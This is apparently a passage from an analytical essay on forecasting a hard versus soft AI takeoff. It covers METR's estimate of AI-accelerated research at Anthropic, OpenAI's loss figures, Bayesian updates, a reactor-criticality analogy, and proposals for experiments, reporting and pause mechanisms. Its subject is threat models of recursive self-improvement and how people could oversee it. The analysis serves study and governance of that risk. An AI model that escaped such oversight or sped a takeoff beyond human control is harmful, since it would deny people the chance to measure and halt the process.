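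High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them, a skill closer to planning. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer doesn't raise a model's score. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than human experts did. A shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall, and a researcher who learns the same amount from fewer experiments needs less compute. But the test gives the model a task to start from, so it doesn't measure whether AI can tell which problems are worth working on.

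### How much faster researchers work

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to ask them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours has worked twelve times as fast, but may have gained very little if the chart wasn't worth two hours of work.

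Anthropic staff estimated a larger gain, a fourfold increase in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview. METR (2026) advises caution about such claims and finds other evidence from the company hard to convert into an estimate of speed. For example, four of 18 people surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three months' work on the tools around it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

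Controlled trials would avoid self-reports, but they have become harder to run. A trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed developers down. A later one, which METR (2026) discusses, gave unreliable results because developers declined to do tasks without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to be in the control group.

Another option is to count output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its shared software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers had become more than twice as productive, provided that each line is as good as before. The productivity gain is smaller than the increase in code because coding is only part of their job. For example, if each doubling of code raised a researcher's total output by 26%, eight times the code would give about twice the output. Some of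 Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

### Why large speed-ups shrink

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs, and finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Suppose that AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. A day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 days, so labour is 1.8 times as productive. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each, algorithms improve 1.35 times as fast. If better algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and growth in training compute still supplies as much as before, overall progress is (1.35 + 1)/2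 = 1.17 times as fast, an increase of 17%.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up on that work | Research labour | Algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.35 times | 1.17 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 2.0 times | 1.41 times | 1.20 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |

The share of the work that AI can do matters far more than how fast AI does it. If people still do half of the work, making AI a hundred times as fast as people instead of ten times hardly shortens the total time.

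Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. If software has doubled the overall pace, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three, which requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, she guesses that labour must now be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because self-reports have been unreliable.

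The calculation does bear on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which past data left very uncertain. Taking the square root of each input assumes an elasticity of 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights, research effort could at most double, so algorithms couldn't improve 2.5 times as fast. A doubling that AI really caused would therefore be evidence against such tight bottlenecks, unless AI had also found ways to get more out of each experiment.

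### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on staff, training compute and the test scores of unreleased models. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

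The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

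METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, other causes account for 0.2 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure to update their simulation.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Most of the tests also have clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the findings may not carry over to messier real work. Lorica still considers the central result significant,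 partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

OpenAI has released a different measure of how fast its models improve. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models and proposed that AI companies use it as a shared measure of progress.

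*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the figures for 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the models' perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely continuations they choose between) used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

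The sevenfold ratio overstates how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, because it measures only pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do much more. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training, in which models learned to reason through problems step by step, and pretraining loss does not measure that progress. The old rate of improvement in loss was therefore very low, and dividing by it accounts for part of the sevenfold ratio.

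In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), makes the same point about what loss leaves out. Kaplan also responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI admits that its code sample is small, and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

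Broader indices of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's suggested explanation, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. If so, a model that predicts text much better won't necessarily solve problems much better. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to measure the feedback loop by loss alone.

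### Sceptical readings

In September 2026 Naam, who had already criticized the use of benchmarks to estimate how long a task AI can handle, wrote an essay titled *Where's the intelligence explosion?* That question also applies to these data. An explosion would appear as a line that keeps getting steeper, whereas a single change of slope could have many causes.

AI progress has sped up before, when AI agents were too weak to have done much of the research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models. Three of the four measures it examined sped up. The fourth, an index based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. New training methods can therefore almost double the pace of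 progress on some measures and leave others unchanged.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) uses this history to question METR's explanation. The 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Each company has sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later.

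Combined data from several companies can even show growth accelerating when no individual company's growth has. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an equally ordinary explanation of OpenAI's loss curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026, close to the break in the curve, as the product of two years of research. Applying two years of human ideas and unused compute within a few months would make loss drop quickly even if AI had contributed nothing. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the fast decline will end once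 OpenAI has used up the backlog.

METR agrees that other factors probably influenced Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the pace is still high. Unreleased models add some support to this view. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the old one.

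These readings fit the past about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. On nostalgebraist's reading, the trend line keeps its new slope until somebody finds another improvement as large as reasoning models.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

METR's case that the cause is AI rather than reasoning models relies on evidence it can't publish. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,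 so publishing it might not settle the question.

Anthropic also has a stake in this number, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

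In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

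OpenAI has redacted less because it chose what to publish. It deserves credit for releasing figures that show its agents failing, but nobody outside the company has checked the AI system that grades those agents. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand to see METR's full report. Until someone independent can publish such data in full, forecasters have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement as well as how to interpret its numbers.

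### Updating the odds on a doubled pace

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this evidence should change her probabilities. She multiplies her earlier probability for each outcome by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome is the true one, then divides each result by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% for hard takeoff, 40% for soft takeoff and 30% for no singularity. She splits the last into 20% for futures in which AI speeds up research but the feedback loop stalls or governments halt it, and 10% for futures in which AI barely helps. She then learns that a leading company's pace of research has doubled by late 2026 and that outside evaluators attribute most of the increase to AI.

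If AI barely helps, the pace might still double for another reason. Epoch AI's index nearly did so once in about four years, which suggests a chance of about 25% in any one year. The evaluators would also have to be wrong about the cause. If the chance of that is 8%, the observation has a probability of 2%. For the other outcomes she has to guess:

| Outcome | Before | Chance of the observation | Product | After |
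|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 40% | 12.0% | 46% |
| Soft takeoff | 40% | 25% | 10.0% | 38% |
| No singularity: AI helps, but the loop stalls or stops | 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 15% |
| No singularity: AI barely helps | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. Here the observation is twenty times as probable before a hard takeoff as it would be if AI barely helps, which nearly rules out the hypothesis in the last row. It is only 1.6 times as probable before a hard takeoff as before a soft one, and this puts hard takeoff ahead only because she guessed 40% and 25% for those two probabilities.

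Someone could reasonably guess the reverse, because a doubling fits the gradual speed-up that people who expect a soft takeoff have long predicted. Yudkowsky expects a takeoff with little warning, which would make a visible doubling beforehand less likely. The next table keeps the starting odds but changes the guesses. In the last row, the forecaster ignores METR's view of the cause and uses only the doubled pace. This makes the observation more likely under every outcome, because the pace might have doubled for reasons unrelated to AI.

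| Chance of the observation (in the order above) | Hard | Soft | Stalls or stops | Barely helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, before the observation | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 40%, 25%, 20%, 2% | 46% | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| 15%, 40%, 20%, 2% (hard takeoff gives little warning) | 18% | 65% | 16% | 1% |
| 55%, 44%, 40%, 25% (METR's view of the cause ignored) | 37% | 39% | 18% | 6% |

The probability that AI barely helps falls in every case, and by a factor of ten if she trusts METR's attribution. The probability of hard takeoff rises or falls depending on what she already believed about the warning signs, and in the last row it almost equals that of soft takeoff. The doubled pace is strong evidence that AI is helping with research, but she can infer little from it about how fast a takeoff would be.

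OpenAI's rising success rates and falling loss don't justify making the same update two more times, because all three observations may share a cause, such as better coding agents at every company.

### An observation that would separate hard from soft takeoff

The best candidate for distinguishing the two is the time each successive doubling of software efficiency takes when AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. If a doubling takes less time than the one before under those conditions, the cause can't be that the company bought more compute or handed more of the work to AI.

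Suppose that the first doubling takes three months and that superintelligence is ten doublings away:

| | First | Second | Third | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 25% shorter | 3 months | 2.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 months |
| Each doubling 20% longer | 3 months | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 years |

The two histories look the same after one doubling but are easy to tell apart after three. If the forecaster thought such a run of shorter doublings was ten times as likely before a hard takeoff as before a soft one, her odds of 46 to 38 in favor of a hard takeoff would become about 12 to 1.

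Current data fall far short of this. People still direct the research at both companies, and OpenAI says its compute has grown significantly since 2025, which may explain part of the rise in the number of experiments its researchers run. The ability indices are also based on test scores, and nobody knows how many points separate today's models from superintelligence.

The measurement would also come late. In the faster history, the third doubling ends about seven months after AI takes over the research, a little over four months before superintelligence. A forecaster could get an earlier answer by watching whether the pace at Anthropic keeps rising from twice the old rate to three or four times, or stays at twice, as nostalgebraist's explanation predicts. That would be weaker evidence, because automating a growing share of the work can raise the pace for a while even if the feedback loop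 alone would slow down.

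## Whether the odds can be learned only by building the systems

The most direct way to tell a hard takeoff from a soft one is to measure how quickly AI improves once it has taken over AI research, but by then a hard takeoff might be nearly over. If no earlier evidence can replace that measurement, we can learn the odds only by building the systems in question. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has long defended a milder version of this view.

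### Goertzel's case for experiments

In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel criticized the "Scary Idea", his name for the claim by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity. Part of the argument was that a hard takeoff was fairly likely once AI reached a certain level. Goertzel agreed that a hard takeoff was possible, but he didn't know "how to estimate the odds of one occurring with any high confidence". He added that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a reader followed up by asking the institute to state its probabilities and explain how it had arrived at them.

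Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to develop a theory of machine intelligence and ethics by observing how they behaved. People would then know far more when deciding whether to pause or to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that it was hard to judge how realistic extreme self-improvement was because nobody had ever experimented with it. They considered comparisons with nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific". Unknown bottlenecks might slow the process down, or an AI might discover new principles of physics or computation that sped it up. They hoped progress would be slow enough for researchers to revise their theories at each stage. They also wanted serious work to start soon, because the same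 ideas would take longer to develop on 2012 computers than on later ones.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of a 2013 discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In it, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser (not Yudkowsky), expected to learn some strategic facts not "from a philosopher's chair, but from trying to build the systems". His examples were about how hard it is to give an AI good goals, so they don't support a claim about the odds of takeoff, although people sometimes look for one there.

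Goertzel's plan to learn the odds by experiment also requires an estimate of them before the experiments begin. He considered early systems safe to study because he thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Someone who thought an early system might take off would consider the first experiment too dangerous to run.

### An argument that building is the only way

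Goertzel and Pitt wanted theory and experiment to advance together, which is weaker than saying that nothing but building will do. The stronger claim needs three premises:

- The odds depend on properties of AI systems that nobody has built.
- Theory can't derive those properties from what we already know.
- Experiments on weaker systems can't reveal them.

A forecaster can give odds on the speed of a takeoff today, even though it will depend on systems that don't exist yet, because a probability describes what she knows. In the same way, she can give odds on a die before seeing all its faces. Building the systems would improve her estimate. Some of the factors that affect the speed are already visible. For instance, GovAI reports that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Other factors, such as whether governments will halt the work, aren't properties of AI.

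Nobody can currently calculate the returns to AI research from theory. Physicists couldn't calculate how readily uranium absorbs neutrons from theory alone either, but they measured it in small samples and then used theory to work out what a large reactor would do. Theory can also exclude some outcomes before anyone builds the systems. If each round of self-improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, Ord's proof rules out growth to infinity in a finite time, however large the gains from each round, but it doesn't rule out a hard takeoff.

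The argument depends mostly on the premise about weaker systems. Yudkowsky gave a reason to believe something like it in the 2013 conversation. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel all worked, he would trust the next one to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule gives one in 1,002.) But an AI that becomes superintelligent enters circumstances unlike those of its tests, so its next action is no longer a draw from the same barrel. He was discussing whether an AI would stay safe, but the same worry applies to measurements of research made while people still direct it. It doesn't rule out every extrapolation, however, because extrapolation worked for the first nuclear reactor, which also did something no earlier pile of uranium had done.

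### What Fermi's team learned from smaller piles

In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Yudkowsky used the reactor to warn how little separates a pile that dies down from one that runs away. The outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. With k at 0.9994, 10,000 neutrons lead to 9,994, then 9,988, and the reaction fades, while with k at 1.0006 they lead to 10,006, then 10,012, and it grows. Someone who assumed that 57 layers of bricks would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

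Yet Enrico Fermi's team knew roughly where the pile would become critical, because a pile below that point still multiplies neutrons. Suppose a small source feeds neutrons into the pile. Each one leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total, including the original neutron, is 1 + k + k² + ..., which equals 1/(1−k) when k is below 1.

| k | Total neutrons per source neutron, 1/(1−k) | Reciprocal, 1−k |
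|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.9994 | 1,667 | 0.0006 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Zero or below |

A nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.9994 is harmless in that its reaction stops when the neutron source is removed. But it can be distinguished from a pile with a factor of 0.5, because it multiplies the source's neutrons more than 800 times as much.

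The last column gives a way to predict the critical point. Suppose a pile produces 6.25 neutrons per source neutron with 40 layers and 16.7 with 50. The reciprocals are 0.16 and 0.06. If the reciprocal keeps falling by 0.01 a layer, it reaches zero, the critical point, at layer 56. Fermi's team did a more careful version of this calculation, with corrections for the pile's size and shape.

The team had first built about thirty smaller piles. The earliest, in 1941, showed that even an infinitely large pile of the same materials would have a k of only 0.87, so the team looked for purer uranium and graphite. Physicists had also discovered the late neutrons, which make a reactor slow enough to control, by irradiating small samples in 1939. Before the team built a critical pile, they had evidence about whether the reaction would grow and how quickly.

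### A multiplication factor for AI research

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* asked whether AI might also have a critical mass, and whether anyone could work out how much intelligence it takes. Jones's equation suggests what to measure. Suppose that hiring and buying chips raise a company's research effort by n per cent a year, and that each 1% gain in software efficiency raises effort by a further m per cent because the AI gets more useful. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. If g is the growth rate of efficiency, then:

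g = r(n + mg), so g = rn/(1 − rm)

Without feedback, g would be rn, so feedback multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1−k), where k is r times m. The same formula applies to the pile. When k is 0.6, progress eventually runs 2.5 times as fast as it would without feedback, and the multiplier grows without limit as k approaches 1. The loop can accelerate without extra people or chips only if k exceeds 1.

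Researchers could in principle estimate k for successive AI systems and extrapolate to the point where it reaches 1, but AI research would be much harder to measure than a pile, partly because its pace takes so long to settle. Suppose λ is 0.6, outside inputs to research triple every year, and feedback suddenly begins with k at 0.5. The pace would eventually double, but it would have risen by only about a third after one year and about three-quarters after three. By then the company would have replaced its AI several times, and k would have changed. One-off gains can also raise the pace for a while, so the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show that k is 0.5.

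Each new layer of a pile is also much like the last, so k rises in small, predictable steps. But a new generation of AI might raise k from 0.8 to 1.1, and researchers would never see a reading just below 1. Physicists could relate the size of a pile to the number of neutrons it would lose through its surface, but nobody has a theory that relates an AI's abilities to m.

Physicists could also rely on neutrons behaving the same way in large piles as in small ones. Small AI models are a less reliable guide to large ones, because some changes improve efficiency much more at large scale, and tests on small models can miss their value. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, these scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

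The reactor example shows that researchers can find a threshold by studying a system that is still below it, even if the system behaves very differently above it. To do the same for AI, they would first have to measure the parts of the loop separately.

### Experiments short of a takeoff

Ho and Whitfill argue that economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose experiments instead. In one, a company would randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of its researchers and count the software improvements each group found. This would help measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which strongly affects the estimated returns to research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and the elasticity is 1, the effective returns are a third of the usual estimates, which puts all the estimates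 below 1.

The experiment is more useful than it might sound, because a company can imitate a world with abundant AI labour by taking compute away from people. In the usual formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, so only their ratio affects how badly a shortage of compute hurts. A hundred times the labour on the same chips has the same ratio as the usual labour on a hundredth of the chips. If the two inputs have equal weights, this is how much research effort would remain:

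| Elasticity | With a quarter of the compute | With a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2% |

A drastic cut in chips would separate the three cases clearly, but a modest one would be hard to interpret, since one group could easily do 16 percentage points better than another by luck. Researchers used to plentiful chips might take months to learn to work with few, so a short trial could make the bottleneck look worse than it is. The experiment would also use human researchers, and AI might choose experiments better or worse than they do.

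A second experiment would test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity gave opposite answers because they rest on different assumptions about this. Researchers could try a hundred promising changes at several model sizes and record how well the small results predicted the large ones. Only a few companies can afford to run the tests at the largest size, and the results might not hold for the kinds of changes that AI systems doing research would discover.

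Ho and Whitfill would also measure the gains from better algorithms and better data separately. In the simplest design, they would train four models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. If the new algorithm alone makes training twice as efficient, the new data alone three times and the two together six times, then data accounts for about 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A high share for data would make them less confident in a software intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't be decisive, because AI can also filter, check and generate data.

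None of these experiments measures m, the amount by which better AI raises research effort. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described one that would. He asked how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He was writing in 2008, so only the first was possible even in principle. An AI company could run a similar experiment by giving some teams last year's model and others the newest, with the same number of people and the same compute for experiments.

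If the new model's software is twice as efficient and the teams using it get 1.5 times as much research done, m is log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58. The loop then can't sustain itself if r is 1.2, which makes k 0.7, but it can if r is 1.9, which makes k 1.1. The experiment would therefore narrow the odds only if someone also measured r more precisely. A new model usually has more training compute behind it as well as better software, and the company would have to separate the effects of the two. Staff may also refuse to give up the better model, as developers did in METR's trial.

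A company could even let AI run the whole loop without creating anything more capable than it already has. It could give an older model the chips available when that model was new, and see how close it could get, without human help, to its successor's known abilities. Each round would show how long the loop takes and whether the gains were growing or shrinking. This would be the nearest thing to one of Fermi's smaller piles. But it would be expensive, and the older model might fail only because it couldn't do some essential task, which would reveal little about a successor that could do it.

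Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question. They point out that the model behind the estimates might be wrong, since it sets no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, though even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Experiments can still narrow the odds a good deal, and most of these experiments need only the kinds of AI that companies already have.

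### Evidence that arrives during the event

Even if building the systems would reveal the odds, the answer might come too late to use. This is the main worry in GovAI's September 2026 paper, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped to write in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*). Hinton and his co-authors judge that AI's contribution to research hasn't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but is probably approaching it. Once an explosion begins, they write, "the window for action may close".

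They illustrate this with Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that pace, AI would advance in eleven weeks as much as it does in about two years at today's rate, so the investigators would be describing systems that the company had long since replaced. Ord makes the related point that the loop may speed up AI's abilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's capacity to understand and respond.

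People would have much to find out in that time. Hinton and his co-authors think that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but they base this on limited data and simplified models. They found mixed evidence on whether compute would limit progress, indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit it. The supply of new training data could also limit progress, especially in fields such as biology, where AI may have to wait for physical experiments.

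One reply, from Goertzel's essay, is that the path to an AI capable of a hard takeoff would be somewhat gradual. That may be right, but progress that is gradual inside a company can still surprise everyone else. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not see such a change until it was well advanced.

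A better reply is to collect evidence earlier and slow the process down meanwhile. To give economists the figures they need to estimate r, Hinton and his co-authors want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Hinton and his co-authors also suggest limits on how much AI's abilities can increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads. Since a fast takeoff would happen faster than governments normally pass laws, they would have to prepare these measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence came in.

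Fermi's team worked in a similar way. They kept rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside the pile as they built it. On the day of the test they pulled the last rod out a little at a time, and after each step they checked that the neutron count levelled off where Fermi had predicted. If a reading had been wrong, they could have pushed the rods back in.

An AI company would be harder to stop so neatly, because it would have to trust its competitors to pause too. The paper therefore calls for ways to verify agreements to pause. Hinton and his co-authors also warn that a government could abuse its power by slowing every company except one it favoured. But if these measures worked, people could learn from the early rounds of the loop before deciding whether to allow the later ones.

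### What a single takeoff could teach

We could not tell from a completed takeoff how probable it had been, just as we can't tell from one wet day whether a 30% forecast of rain was right. If we assume, as Laplace's rule does, that every underlying chance of a hard takeoff was equally likely beforehand, one hard takeoff raises the estimate from a half to two-thirds, but the central 90% range for the underlying chance still runs from 22% to 97%. More cases would narrow that range, but nobody can repeat the first takeoff, and any later one would happen in a world that already had superintelligence. It is also unclear what the repeated cases would have in common, which is the reference class problem again.

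The objection is weaker if people record more than the outcome. Fermi's first critical run was also a single case and lasted 28 minutes, but physicists could calculate k to four decimal places from the rate at which the neutrons doubled and what they knew about delayed neutrons. They could then work out what a slightly larger or smaller pile would have done. A takeoff would also produce a long series of measurements of how much each improvement helped, how long each round took, and how much compute it used. With a good theory, researchers could use these to estimate what would have happened with half as many chips or a slower training process.

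How much building the systems would reveal about the odds depends on why the odds were uncertain beforehand. If the speed of takeoff depends almost entirely on r, the need for compute and the length of each round, then our uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing those numbers, and one well-measured run could remove much of it. If the speed depends on whether somebody happens to have a brilliant idea, or whether one government orders a pause, we might be able to use the same measurements to explain what happened but still not know how easily it could have gone differently.
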